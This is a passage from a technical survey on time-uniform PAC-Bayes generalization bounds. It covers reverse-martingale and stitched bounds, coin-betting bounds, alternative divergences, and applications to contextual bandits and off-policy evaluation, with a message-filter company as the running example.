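Chugg and colleagues solve this problem with an argument that runs backward in time, using a tool from *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (Manole and Ramdas, 2021). The tool applies to exchangeable data, which means that reordering the first t messages never changes their joint distribution. Independent messages from one source are exchangeable, and so are messages drawn at random without replacement from an archive, even though each draw affects what remains.

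Let G_t be a record that contains every message after time t in order, but the first t messages only as an unordered pile. As t grows, more messages go into the pile and the record loses information, which makes it a reverse filtration. Manole and Ramdas compare it to the knowledge of an "amnesic oracle", who knows the whole future but has forgotten the order of past events. A process M_t is a reverse submartingale if G_t determines M_t and

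E[M_t | G_{t+1}] ≥ M_{t+1}.

Any convex function φ of the running mean has this property. To prove it, take t + 1 messages and let R̂^(−i) be the observed error of a fixed filter when message i is left out. Each loss appears in t of these t + 1 averages, with weight 1/t each time, so the average of the R̂^(−i) is exactly R̂_{t+1}. Convexity then gives

φ(R̂_{t+1}) ≤ (1/(t + 1)) Σ φ(R̂^(−i)).

Given G_{t+1}, each message in the pile is equally likely to have arrived last. Removing the last message turns R̂_{t+1} into R̂_t, so the right-hand side equals E[φ(R̂_t) | G_{t+1}].

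For example, suppose that a filter with a true failure rate of ½ has failed on one of four messages, so the divergence is kl(¼‖½) = 0.131. With probability ¼, the failure was on the last message, and the observed failure rate after three messages was 0. Otherwise it was 1/3. Given one failure in four messages, the average divergence after three messages is therefore ¼ × 0.693 + ¾ × 0.057 = 0.216, which is larger than 0.131.

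Ville's inequality has a reverse form. For a nonnegative reverse submartingale and any starting time n,

P(M_t ≥ u for some t ≥ n) ≤ E[M_n]/u.

To see why, we can read the process backwards from a horizon T to time n, stopping at the first value of at least u, if there is one. Given that we find such a value, the expected value at time n is at least u, so E[M_n] is at least u times the probability that such a value exists. This is Doob's inequality for submartingales. In forward time, it bounds the process only up to a chosen horizon, because the expected value at the horizon may keep growing as the horizon moves later. In reverse, we always end at n, so T can go to infinity without changing the bound.

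The company does not need the oracle's knowledge. The conclusion holds for all t ≥ n simultaneously, so it also holds at any stopping time that depends on the messages seen so far.

### A bound for every sample size from n onwards

Fix n and, for t ≥ n, let

M_t(θ) = exp(n kl(R̂_t(θ)‖R(θ)))/ξ(n).

This is a convex function of the running mean, and for independent data its expected value at t = n is at most 1. Averaging over the prior gives another reverse submartingale. The change of measure and the reverse Ville inequality then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every t ≥ n and for every ρ,

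E_ρ[kl(R̂_t(θ)‖R(θ))] ≤ (KL(ρ‖ν) + log(ξ(n)/δ))/n.

Because kl is convex, the left-hand side is at least kl(E_ρ[R̂_t(θ)] ‖ E_ρ[R(θ)]), so the company can invert the bound as before. At t = n the bound is as tight as the fixed-time bound, and it also holds at every later time.

For a given posterior, however, the right-hand side does not shrink as t grows past n. If the filter still has no failures after 100,000 messages, a bound that starts at n = 1,000 still gives 1.21%, compared with 0.0144% for the fixed-time bound. Replacing the n in the exponent by t would break the proof, because exp(t kl)/ξ(t) is not a reverse submartingale either. If the fair coin lands heads three times in a row, the ratio is 8/2.89 = 2.77 after the third toss and must have been 4/2.5 = 1.6 after the second, so it falls going backwards in time.

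### A bound for every sample size

To cover every t ≥ 1 with a bound that keeps improving, Chugg and colleagues use stitching. They apply the previous bound with n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and divide δ among these starting points. At time t they use the latest starting point, which is t rounded down to a power of two:

t̄ = 2^⌊log₂ t⌋.

With probability at least 1 − δ, at every t ≥ 1 and for every ρ,

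E_ρ[kl(R̂_t(θ)‖R(θ))] ≤ (KL(ρ‖ν) + log(ξ(t̄)/δ) + IL_t)/t̄,

where IL_t = log((π²/6) log₂²(2t)) is the same iterated-logarithm term that stitching added in the previous section.

The table gives the upper bounds on the failure rate for an observed error of 1% at each sample size, again with KL(ρ‖ν) = 5, δ = 0.05 and 2√n in place of ξ(n).

| Bound | 1,000 messages | 1,023 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
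| Fixed-time, for that size only | 3.41% | 3.38% | 3.37% |
| All t ≥ 1,000 | 3.41% | 3.41% | 3.41% |
| All t ≥ 1 | 6.00% | 6.00% | 4.06% |

Both 1,000 and 1,023 round down to 512, so the last bound divides by 512 in both cases and doesn't tighten with the 23 extra messages. At 1,024 messages the divisor doubles, and the bound falls by almost two percentage points. Rounding causes most of the loosening at 1,000 messages, where the formula with IL_t but no rounding would give 4.1%.

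Chugg and colleagues point out that the factor of two between starting points is only a convenience. If each starting point is instead 10% larger than the last, the bound at 1,000 messages uses the starting point 956. IL_t rises from 5.3 to 9.1 because there are more starting points, but the bound at 1,000 messages drops to 4.7%. The bound is also 4.7% at 1,024 messages, which is worse than with doubling.

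A company that will not check the bound before 1,000 messages can get a tighter bound by starting there. If it applies the bound with n = 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, 61% of δ goes to the first starting point. If the observed error is still 1%, the bound is then 3.5% at 1,000 messages and 2.7% at 2,000.

For this filter, the unexpected Bernstein bound with λ = 1/3, from an earlier section, is still a better choice than the kl bound for all t ≥ 1. It gives 3.6% at 1,000 messages and also holds at every sample size. The kl bound is better when the company has little idea of the failure rate in advance. If the filter failed on half of its messages, the Bernstein margin with that λ would never fall below 10.8 points, whereas the kl margin would be 3.4 points at 10,000 messages. Coin-betting, covered in the next section, avoids the rounding by giving a bound of kl form in forward time.

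### What the data must satisfy

Unlike the supermartingale bounds, the reverse argument requires a fixed loss function, and it allows messages to depend on one another only if they are exchangeable. If the company scored early and late messages by different rules, swapping two messages would change the running mean, and the leave-one-out step would fail. The step also fails for a filter that retrains after each message, because its total number of errors depends on the order of the messages. The company may still change the posterior ρ over a fixed set of filters as often as it likes.

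Exchangeability is enough for the leave-one-out step, but the two kl bounds also assume independent messages from one source. Suppose a single coin toss at installation decides whether a filter gets every message right or every message wrong. The losses are exchangeable, and the expected loss R(θ) is ½. The observed error is always 0 or 1, and the divergence of either value from ½ is log 2 = 0.69. In the example with 1,000 messages, B is only 0.0121, so the kl inequality always fails. Half the time the company sees no failures and wrongly concludes that R(θ) is at most 1.21%. The proof fails because it requires the expected value of exp(n kl) to be at most 2√n, and here it is 2^n.

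An audit can meet all these conditions if the company draws messages at random, with replacement, from last year's archive and tests a fixed list of filters on them. The draws are then independent, and the bound applies to the failure rate on that archive.

Data from a live stream are often not exchangeable. Suppose that a filter fails on 1% of messages until fraudsters discover a wording that gets past it, and on 5% from then on. In exchangeable data, any given set of failures would be as likely to come early as late, but here failures are more common later. The stream also has no single failure rate R(θ) for the kl bound to limit. The supermartingale bounds still apply, but they limit the average conditional risk since monitoring began, which can stay close to 1% long after the filter has started to fail on 5% of new messages.

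## How does coin-betting give tighter bounds?

At 1,000 messages, most of the loosening in the previous section's time-uniform kl bound came from rounding the sample size down to a power of two. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun and colleagues, 2023) avoids the rounding by using a betting game that runs forward in time. The resulting bound holds at every sample size and is about as tight as Maurer's fixed-time bound.

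### A bet against a hypothesised failure rate

Take one filter θ and suppose that someone claims its risk is m. A bettor who doubts the claim starts with one pound. Before message i arrives, the bettor chooses a number λ_i using only the past, and the message then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ_i(f(Z_i, θ) − m).

A positive λ_i is a bet that the loss will exceed m, and a negative one is a bet that it will fall below m. Wealth can't become negative if λ_i stays between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m.

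If the claim is true, each factor has a conditional mean of 1, and the wealth is a nonnegative martingale. By Ville's inequality, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 pounds, so reaching it is strong evidence against m. The values of m for which the wealth has not yet reached 20 pounds form a 95% confidence sequence for the risk.

Suppose the claimed failure rate is 2% and the filter makes no mistakes. A bettor who always uses λ = −1/(1 − m) multiplies the wealth by 1/0.98 at each message and passes 20 pounds after 149 messages, but would lose everything at the first failure. With λ = −0.5, a failure costs only about half the wealth, but reaching 20 pounds takes 302 messages.

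### Regret against the best constant bet

The best λ depends on results that the bettor has not yet seen. To find it in hindsight for a 0/1 loss, write λ = (b − m)/(m(1 − m)), where b lies between 0 and 1. After k failures in n messages, a bettor who used this λ throughout has

(b/m)^k ((1 − b)/(1 − m))^(n−k)

pounds. This is the likelihood of the data under a failure rate of b, divided by their likelihood under m. It is largest at b = k/n, where its logarithm is exactly n kl(k/n‖m). The binary KL divergence is therefore the log wealth, per message, of the best constant bet in hindsight.

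For losses between 0 and 1, the best constant bet does at least as well as this formula with the observed error in place of k/n. Orabona and Jun (2022) prove this in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, using the fact that log(1 + λ(x − m)) is concave in x and so lies above its chord between x = 0 and x = 1.

The bettor's regret is the log wealth of the best constant bet minus the bettor's own log wealth. In 1996, Thomas Cover and Erik Ordentlich analysed a stock investment strategy that keeps this regret small on every sequence of losses. The strategy divides the initial pound among all values of b with density 1/(π√(b(1 − b))) and lets each part grow separately.

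To bound its regret, write the factor for a loss x as (b/m)x + ((1 − b)/(1 − m))(1 − x). Multiplying out n such factors gives a sum of terms b^j(1 − b)^(n−j), with nonnegative coefficients that do not depend on b. The best constant bet and the divided pound have the same coefficients, so the ratio of their wealths is at most the largest ratio between corresponding terms. That ratio is at most

(j/n)^j (1 − j/n)^(n−j) / ∫ b^j(1 − b)^(n−j) / (π√(b(1 − b))) db.

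Cover and Ordentlich showed that this is largest at j = 0 and j = n, where its logarithm is

g_n = log(√π Γ(n + 1)/Γ(n + ½)).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n + 1) = n!. For large n, g_n is close to ½ log(πn). At n = 1,000 it is 4.03, so the divided pound is always worth at least 1/56 of what the best constant bet would have earned.

With this guarantee, the analyst doesn't need to run the betting strategy. Instead, the analyst finds the best constant bet from the data and subtracts g_n from that bet's log wealth. The result is never more than the strategy's log wealth, so if the claim is true, the probability that it ever exceeds log(1/δ) is at most δ.

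### The theorem and its proof

Let W*_n(θ, m) be the wealth of the best constant bet against the claim that filter θ has risk m:

log W*_n(θ, m) = max over λ of Σ log(1 + λ(f(Z_i, θ) − m)),

with λ between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m. Theorem 1 of Jang and colleagues states that, for a prior ν fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every n and for every posterior ρ,

E_ρ[log W*_n(θ, R(θ))] ≤ C_n, where C_n = KL(ρ‖ν) + g_n + log(1/δ).

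The proof gives each filter an imaginary bettor, who uses the divided pound to bet against the filter's true risk R(θ). The bettor has to be imaginary because playing the game requires knowing R(θ). The bettor's wealth W_n(θ) is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1. Therefore, by the general theorem of Chugg and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ, E_ρ[log W_n(θ)] ≤ KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ) for every n and every ρ. By the regret bound, log W*_n(θ, R(θ)) ≤ log W_n(θ) + g_n for every filter and every sequence of losses. Averaging this over ρ completes the proof.

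Jang and colleagues state the theorem for independent data from one source, but the proof requires only that each filter's conditional risk stay constant. Orabona and Jun state their version for a single mean under this condition, and Seldin and colleagues use it in their fixed-time kl inequality.

If the conditional risks change, a weaker bound still holds. The imaginary bettor can bet on f(Z_i, θ) − μ_i(θ), with λ between −1 and 1, and the same regret bound applies. This bounds the average conditional risk, but only with a square-root margin of 2√(C_n/n).

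### A thousand messages without a failure

Suppose that every filter to which ρ gives weight has classified 1,000 messages correctly, with KL(ρ‖ν) = 5 and δ = 0.05. Then C_n = 5 + 4.03 + 3.00 = 12.02. With no failures, the best constant bet against R(θ) has a log wealth of −1,000 log(1 − R(θ)). The theorem and the convexity of −log(1 − x) therefore give

−log(1 − E_ρ[R(θ)]) ≤ 0.01202,

so the failure rate is at most 1.195%.

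Maurer's fixed-time bound gives 1.207%, which is looser than the betting bound even though it only has to hold at one sample size. It is looser because it uses 2√n, an upper limit on the exact constant ξ(n). *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) traces this limit to Stirling's formula. At n = 1,000, 2√n is 63.2, the betting constant is 56.1 and ξ(n) is about 40.3. With the exact constant, the fixed-time bound is 1.16%, so requiring a bound to hold at every sample size loosens it by about 0.03 percentage points here.

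The next table gives upper bounds on the failure rate for an observed error of 1%, with the same divergence and δ.

| Bound | Holds at | 1,000 messages | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time kl, with 2√n | one size chosen in advance | 3.41% | 1.60% | 1.18% |
| Betting | all sizes | 3.40% | 1.60% | 1.18% |
| Stitched kl, previous section | all sizes | 6.00% | 1.84% | 1.27% |
| Unexpected Bernstein, λ = 1/3 | all sizes | 3.6% | 1.46% | 1.24% |

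The betting bound is tighter than the stitched one at all three sizes, but the unexpected Bernstein bound is even tighter at 10,000 messages, where its λ is a good choice. That bound does not include g_n, the extra term that comes from not having to choose λ beforehand.

The betting bound's extra looseness is more noticeable for a single filter chosen before the test, for which the divergence is zero. With no failures in 1,000 messages, the betting bound gives a failure rate of at most 0.70%, compared with 0.30% from the fixed-time Chernoff bound for a test set.

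### Older bounds from a single inequality

Replacing the logarithm in log W*_n by simpler lower bounds turns the theorem into several familiar inequalities. The first uses log(1 + x) ≥ x − x², which holds for x ≥ −0.68. Write S for the sum of the n gaps f(Z_i, θ) − R(θ). The best log wealth is then at least λS − λ²n whenever |λ| ≤ ½, and choosing λ = S/(2n) gives S²/(4n). Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares,

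|E_ρ[R(θ)] − E_ρ[R̂_n(θ)]| ≤ 2√(C_n/n).

This is a time-uniform bound of McAllester's type.

The kl form follows from log W*_n(θ, R(θ)) ≥ n kl(R̂_n(θ)‖R(θ)). Because kl is convex in its two arguments jointly, the theorem implies

kl(E_ρ[R̂_n(θ)] ‖ E_ρ[R(θ)]) ≤ C_n/n.

Pinsker's inequality then gives a margin of √(C_n/(2n)), which is smaller than the McAllester-type margin by a factor of 2√2. With C_n = 12.02 and n = 1,000, the margin is 7.8 percentage points, compared with 21.9 for the McAllester-type bound.

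The third form contains the observed variance, which helps when losses take values between 0 and 1 and vary little. It starts from

log(1 + λx) ≥ λx + (log(1 − |λ|) + |λ|)x² for |x| ≤ 1 and |λ| < 1.

Let ε be the difference between a filter's risk and its observed error, and let V be the average squared distance of its losses from their observed mean. Maximising over λ shows that the filter's best log wealth is at least

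nε²/((4/3)|ε| + 2V + 2ε²).

The next step in the published proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, replacing the average of ε² over ρ by the square of the average ε where the argument needs the opposite inequality. The proof can be repaired by using ε² ≤ |ε| first. The lower bound becomes nε²/((10/3)|ε| + 2V), which is jointly convex in ε and V, and averaging over ρ then gives

|E_ρ[R(θ)] − E_ρ[R̂_n(θ)]| ≤ √(2C_n V̂/n) + 10C_n/(3n),

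where V̂ is the average of V under ρ. This is an empirical Bernstein bound, with a somewhat larger last term than the published one has for large n.

For example, suppose the company scores each filter by a graded loss that averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. At 10,000 messages and a divergence of 5, the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.70 points, compared with 2.6 for the kl form. For the filter with a 1% failure rate, the kl form is tighter, with a margin of 0.60 points compared with 0.95 for empirical Bernstein.

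All three bounds hold whenever the theorem's single inequality does, so the company can calculate all three and report the smallest without dividing δ among them. If it had proved them separately, it would have had to give each a failure probability of δ/3, which would have added log 3 ≈ 1.1 to every C_n.

### Computing the interval without relaxing it

The tightest use of the theorem keeps the logarithm. The analyst considers every way of assigning a hypothetical risk h(θ) to each filter and solves

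maximise E_ρ[h(θ)] subject to E_ρ[log W*_n(θ, h(θ))] ≤ C_n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risks satisfy the constraint at every n, so the maximum is a valid upper bound on the average risk and the minimum is a valid lower bound.

The problem is convex, so a standard solver can handle it. For a fixed b, a single betting factor can be written as bx/m + (1 − b)(1 − x)/(1 − m). Both 1/m and 1/(1 − m) have logarithms that are convex in m, and a sum of functions with convex logarithms also has a convex logarithm. The log wealth is therefore convex in m for each b, and so is its maximum over b.

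For 0/1 losses, the constraint limits the average of the filters' divergences, while the kl form limits the divergence between their average observed and true failure rates. Suppose ρ puts half its weight on a filter with no failures in 1,000 messages and half on one that failed on 10% of them. With C_n = 12.02, the kl form bounds the average failure rate by 9.1%, and the convex program bounds it by 8.9%.

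With continuous parameters, the analyst cannot calculate the averages over ρ exactly, so Jang and colleagues' Monte Carlo version draws several independent groups of filters from ρ and solves the program for each group. Log wealth has no upper limit, so a group's average can be far above the true average, but by Markov's inequality it exceeds e times the true average with probability at most 1/e. With ⌈log(1/δ)⌉ groups, the probability that all of them exceed that level is at most δ. The algorithm therefore multiplies the permitted log wealth by e, takes the largest answer among the groups and adds an allowance for sampling error, with a total failure probability of 3δ.

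Drawing more filters per group reduces the sampling error but doesn't remove the factor e. Since log wealth grows roughly with the square of the gap, that factor alone makes the margin about √e times as wide, an increase of about 65%.

### What the experiments tested

The experiments used two synthetic settings with finitely many predictors. In the first, X is a fair coin toss coded as 0 or 1, θ is 0 or 1, and the loss is Xθ. The prior gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.8 and the posterior gives it 0.9. In the second, X is standard normal, θ takes seven values between −0.75 and 0.75, and the loss is a smooth function of Xθ. The prior and posterior come from binomial distributions with six trials and success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8.

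Jang and colleagues calculated intervals for sample sizes n doubling from 2 to 2^15 = 32,768, and averaged them over 20 repetitions. They compared their method with fixed-time bounds by McAllester, London and Sandler, Maurer, and Tolstikhin and Seldin. They also tested a version of their program with n kl(R̂_n(θ)‖h(θ)) in place of the log wealth. The full method gave narrower intervals than all the fixed-time bounds in both settings. The kl version matched the full method in the first setting, as it must for 0/1 losses, and was close to Maurer's bound in the second.

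These results support the comparison of constants above, but they hardly test the PAC-Bayes part of the bound, because the KL divergence between posterior and prior is only 0.04 in the first setting and 0.15 in the second. A trained neural network would typically have a far larger divergence, and the KL term would then outweigh the differences between these methods.

A third experiment tested the Monte Carlo version with normal distributions over θ and at most 32 data points. This version gave a tighter bound than Maurer's once the groups were large enough, but the allowance for sampling error in Maurer's bound was larger than necessary. That allowance limited the binary KL divergence between the sampled and true averages to √(log(2/δ)/M) for M draws, whereas the standard Chernoff bound gives log(2/δ)/M. For M = 1,024 and δ = 0.05, these limits are 0.060 and 0.0036, so the experiment does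 not show which method is better for continuous parameters.

The bound also has no known formula for its best posterior. Catoni's bound leads to the Gibbs posterior, but that posterior may be suboptimal here. Jang and colleagues leave the best posterior, and numerical methods for finding it, to future work.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Betting also led to a bound with a different penalty. The KL divergence can be very large when the posterior moves a small amount of weight to predictors that the prior considered almost impossible. The total variation distance, TV(ρ, ν), is the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and ν give to any set of predictors, and it stays small in that case. Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, obtained a margin of order

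√((KL(ρ‖ν) TV(ρ, ν) + log(√n/δ))/n),

up to logarithmic factors. Since TV is at most 1, this is never worse than the usual rate, again up to such factors.

Their proof does not use the change-of-measure formula. Let r(θ) = ρ(θ)/ν(θ), and again let S(θ) be the sum of a filter's n gaps. Then

E_ρ[S(θ)] = E_ν[S(θ)] + E_ν[(r(θ) − 1)S(θ)].

The first term involves only the prior, so an ordinary time-uniform bound for one martingale controls it with no divergence at all. For the second, they use the Fenchel–Young inequality, which bounds a product xy by F(x) + F*(y) for a convex function F and its conjugate F*. They take F*(y) = δ exp(y²/(4n)). A bettor's best constant wealth is at least exp(S(θ)²/(4n)), so a regret bound and Ville's inequality keep the average of F*(S(θ)) under the prior below 2√n at all times. The average of F(r(θ) − 1) becomes the new penalty,

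D(ρ, ν; c) = E_ν[|r(θ) − 1| √(log(1 + c²(r(θ) − 1)²))],

which they name the ZCP divergence after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, who had used a similar quantity in online learning. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, at every n and for every ρ, the margin is at most

(√2 D(ρ, ν; √(2n)/δ) + 2 + √(log(2√n/δ)))/√n.

One of their examples has two predictors. The posterior gives the first weight p, and the prior gives it weight p exp(−1/p²). For p = 0.01, the KL divergence is about 100, but its product with the total variation distance is about 1.

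The constants reduce the benefit at ordinary sample sizes. With 1,000 messages and an overall failure probability of 5%, the new margin in this example is 21.6 points, compared with 23.1 for the betting bound with Pinsker's inequality. The company can get a much smaller margin, 6.9 points in total, by assuming that the first predictor always fails, which adds at most one point, and applying the betting bound to the second alone. When the posterior instead puts all its weight on the best of 100 equally likely filters, the total variation distance is close to 1 and the ZCP bound has a margin of 54 points, compared with the 6.3 that Catoni's bound gave.

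The result shows that the KL divergence is not always the penalty that gives the best rate, but it does not yet give the company a better bound for its filters. Kuzborskij and colleagues also bound the average log wealth in terms of their divergence. This leads to kl and empirical Bernstein forms, but with extra logarithmic factors and a less favourable dependence on the divergences. They leave open whether these bounds can be improved.

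For bounds at a single sample size, *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) replaces the KL divergence with Rényi, Hellinger and χ² divergences, and *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) replaces it with a family of power divergences. Chugg and colleagues point out that their time-uniform theorem also works with other divergences, provided that each has its own change-of-measure formula.

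### Better bets

The term g_n comes from one way of dividing the initial pound. Orabona and Jun also analyse a division that, like Balsubramani's density, puts much more money near λ = 0, and obtain confidence sequences whose width shrinks at the iterated-logarithm rate. A bettor can give half the pound to each division, which lowers log wealth by at most log 2 = 0.69 compared with using either alone. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) develops this combination and shows that its regret is of order log n on the worst sequence and log log n on almost every random one. For unbounded data, *Eventually LIL Regret* (2025) proves a similar log log n result for a classical mixture whose regret on the worst sequences has no useful upper bound.

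Orabona (2026), in *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs*, calculates how long different divisions take to refute a false m. Let λ* be the constant bet with the fastest expected growth in log wealth, and let ℓ* be that growth per message. For independent data and small δ, the best divisions need about

(log(1/δ) + log log(1/|λ*|))/ℓ*

messages on average. The double logarithm is the cost of not knowing λ*. Under the division behind g_n, a single logarithm takes its place, so that strategy can need arbitrarily many times more messages as m approaches the true risk and δ shrinks. For a claimed failure rate of 1% and a true rate of 0.9%, |λ*| is about 0.10. With δ = 0.05, the numerator is then about 3.8 for the best divisions and 5.3 for the other, leaving out constants that the theory does not determine. The proof of Jang and colleagues would accept any of these strategies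 that has a regret bound for each filter.

Bets can also be designed for a single sample size. In *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) choose each stake from the current wealth, the estimated variance and the number of observations left. For large independent samples, their 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, like the textbook interval based on the central limit theorem. But it is valid at any sample size and requires only a constant conditional mean. In simulations, once the sample was large enough, it was narrower for every distribution they tried than the interval from STaR-Bets, the best earlier method under that condition.

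This gives a benchmark for how much continual checking widens an interval. For a single filter, the time-uniform interval based on g_n extends about 3.7 standard errors at 1,000 messages and 4.1 at 20,000, roughly twice as far as an interval that is checked only once. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026) simulates estimating the share of watermarked documents among 20,000 that arrive one at a time. Its betting interval was also about twice as wide as the one it was compared with, and the paper attributes the difference to the betting interval being valid at every step.

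## How are these bounds used in contextual bandits and off-policy evaluation?

The company can score every filter on every labelled message, because the label shows which filters were right. Many decisions give less feedback. Suppose the company also attaches one of 20 warnings to each suspicious message, hoping the customer will report the message. It sees how the customer reacts to the warning it chose, but not how that customer would have reacted to the other 19.

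This is a contextual bandit problem. In round i, the learner sees a context x_i (the message), chooses an action a_i (the warning) and receives a reward r_i between 0 and 1 (here 1 if the customer reports the message). A policy π gives each action a probability π(a|x) in context x, and the policy's value v(π) is its expected reward. The policy that chose the actions in the company's records is called the logging policy. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate the value of a different policy, called the target policy.

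### Reweighting the log

The average reward in the log estimates the value of the logging policy. To estimate the target's value, the analyst gives more weight to actions that the target would choose more often. Let q_i(a|x) be the probability with which the logging policy chose action a in round i. The importance-weighted estimate is

v̂_n(π) = (1/n) Σ w_i r_i, where w_i = π(a_i|x_i)/q_i(a_i|x_i).

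If the target policy would use a warning 40% of the time and the logging policy used it 5% of the time, each logged use of the warning counts eight times.

To find the estimate's mean, hold the past and the context x_i fixed, and write r(x, a) for the expected reward of action a in context x. Then

E[w_i r_i | F_{i−1}, x_i] = Σ_a q_i(a|x_i) · (π(a|x_i)/q_i(a|x_i)) · r(x_i, a) = Σ_a π(a|x_i) r(x_i, a).

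The logging probabilities cancel. If contexts and rewards come from fixed distributions, averaging over x_i then gives v(π), so the errors w_i r_i − v(π) are martingale differences. The logging policy may change after every round in response to earlier results, because the calculation uses only its probabilities for the current round.

For the cancellation to work, the company must record each probability before drawing the action, and then draw the action with that probability. If it records 10% for a warning it uses 5% of the time, that warning's contribution to the estimate is half what it should be. The logging policy must also give a positive probability to every action the target might choose. This rules out logs from algorithms that always take the action with the highest upper confidence bound, since they do not randomise.

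### The price of rare actions

Suppose that no logging probability is ever below ε. The weighted reward w_i r_i then lies between 0 and 1/ε. A variable with that range could have a variance as large as 1/(4ε²), but large weights are rare, and so

E[(w_i r_i)² | F_{i−1}, x_i] ≤ Σ_a q_i(a|x_i) (π(a|x_i)/q_i(a|x_i))² = Σ_a π(a|x_i) w(a) ≤ 1/ε,

where w(a) is the weight of action a. The variance is therefore at most 1/ε as well. A bound that uses only the range has a margin of order 1/(ε√n), and a Bernstein bound has one of order 1/√(εn).

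If the company has chosen among its 20 warnings uniformly at random, ε is 0.05. Take n = 10,000, KL(ρ‖ν) = 5 and δ = 0.05, where ν and ρ are now distributions over policies. With the best λ, the PAC-Bayes-Bernstein inequality for martingales gives a margin in either direction of

2√((e − 2)(KL(ρ‖ν) + log(2/δ))/(εn)) = 2√(0.718 × 8.69/500) = 0.22.

The Hoeffding–Azuma margin is 0.42. If the estimated value is 0.60, the Bernstein interval runs from 0.38 to 0.82, which is too wide for most decisions. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 200,000 rounds.

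Flynn and colleagues also give a kl bound for this setting. Multiplying the weighted rewards by ε puts them between 0 and 1 and keeps their conditional mean constant, so the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality applies. In the example, this bound gives an interval from 0.44 to 0.79. Another option is to clip the weights at a chosen limit 1/τ. Clipping can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound on the clipped policy value, with τ in place of ε, is also a lower bound on the true value.

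### Bandits that learn as they act

A bandit algorithm is its own logging policy. It has to try every action to learn which is best, but it earns less reward when it chooses a poor one. Its regret in a round is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy it played. In 2011 Yevgeny Seldin and several co-authors applied PAC-Bayes bounds to this problem, starting with multi-armed bandits, which have K actions and no contexts.

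The algorithms of Seldin and colleagues choose actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with the estimated rewards, and keep every probability at or above a floor ε_t. This exploration adds at most Kε_t to the regret per round. In their first paper, they used kl and Hoeffding–Azuma bounds, whose error is of order 1/(ε_t√t). Balancing this error against the regret from exploration gives a total regret of order K^{1/2}t^{3/4}. This is the rate given in the later papers, but the theorem in the first paper has K^{3/4}t^{3/4}. In *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2011), Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues switched to a Bernstein inequality, whose error is of order 1/√(ε_t t). The best floor is then ε_t = K^{−2/3}t^{−1/3}, and the total regret is of order K^{1/3}t^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors.

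The paper that introduced the Bernstein bound for every sample size simplified the analysis with an equal-weights prior over actions, so that the KL divergence is at most log K. Write Δ(ρ) for the expected regret of a distribution ρ over actions and Δ̂_t(ρ) for its importance-weighted estimate. Seldin and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every round t where ε_t is not too small and for every ρ,

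|Δ(ρ) − Δ̂_t(ρ)| ≤ 2√(2(e − 2)(log K + 2 log(t + 1) + log(2/δ))/(tε_t)).

The extra 2 under the square root arises because regret compares two weighted rewards, so its variance is at most 2/ε_t per round.

Other methods already had regret bounds of order √(Kt), up to a factor of √(log K), and the theorem compares even less well once constants are included. For two actions that succeed 50% and 60% of the time, the theorem limits the regret per round to 0.78 after 10,000 rounds. No policy can have regret above 0.10 per round in this example, and the bound falls below 0.10 only after about nine million rounds.

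The algorithm did better in simulations than its bound guarantees. Seldin and colleagues simulated this two-action game with EXP3, an existing algorithm of the same exponential form, for 10,000 rounds in 1,000 repetitions and for ten million rounds in 100 repetitions. EXP3 had much lower regret than its variant EXP3.P.1. It matched or beat UCB1, a standard algorithm based on upper confidence bounds, until about two million rounds, after which UCB1 was better. The cumulative variance of EXP3's regret estimate was close to 2Kt, whereas the proof allows 2t/ε_t, which is 71 times as much after 10,000 rounds with the floor used in the simulation. A proof that the variance stays near 2Kt would give a regret bound of order √(Kt), but Seldin and colleagues had no such proof.

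PAC-Bayes has more to offer when there are contexts, because the prior can then favour simple policies. Seldin, Auer and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Contextual Bandits*, consider N contexts and the K^N rules that assign one action to each. They construct a prior for which

KL(ρ‖ν) ≤ N·I(S;A) + K log N + K log K.

Here I(S;A) is the mutual information between context and action, with all contexts weighted equally. It is zero for a policy that ignores the context and at most log K for any policy. With 100 contexts and 20 actions, the right-hand side is 152 for a policy that always takes the same action, 262 for one that divides the contexts equally among three actions, and 452 for one that divides them equally among all 20. A uniform prior over all rules gives 300 for any single rule, so the structured prior helps only when the best policy is fairly simple.

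Seldin and colleagues compared their algorithm with EXP4.P, the best existing algorithm they knew of for a harder version of the problem, in which an adversary may choose the rewards. EXP4.P has a regret bound of order √(KtN log K), which grows more slowly with t than the new algorithm's bound, but it needs about K^{N+1} operations per round, compared with about K for the new algorithm. In a simulation with 100 contexts, 20 actions and four million rounds, the new algorithm had lower regret than separate bandits for each context, except when all 20 actions were needed, where it did almost as well. The bound on regret per round became informative after a million rounds in the easiest case and after four million in all cases. Even then it was of limited use, because the best action succeeded 60% of the time and the others 50%, so the true regret per round could not exceed 0.10.

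Flynn and colleagues compared several such algorithms and concluded that the PAC-Bayes regret bounds were all loose and that the algorithms based on them performed noticeably worse than the best alternatives. They attribute this to crude upper bounds on the variance. They had better results with policies learned from an existing log, where PAC-Bayes gave informative guarantees even for randomised neural networks.

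### One policy, fixed in advance

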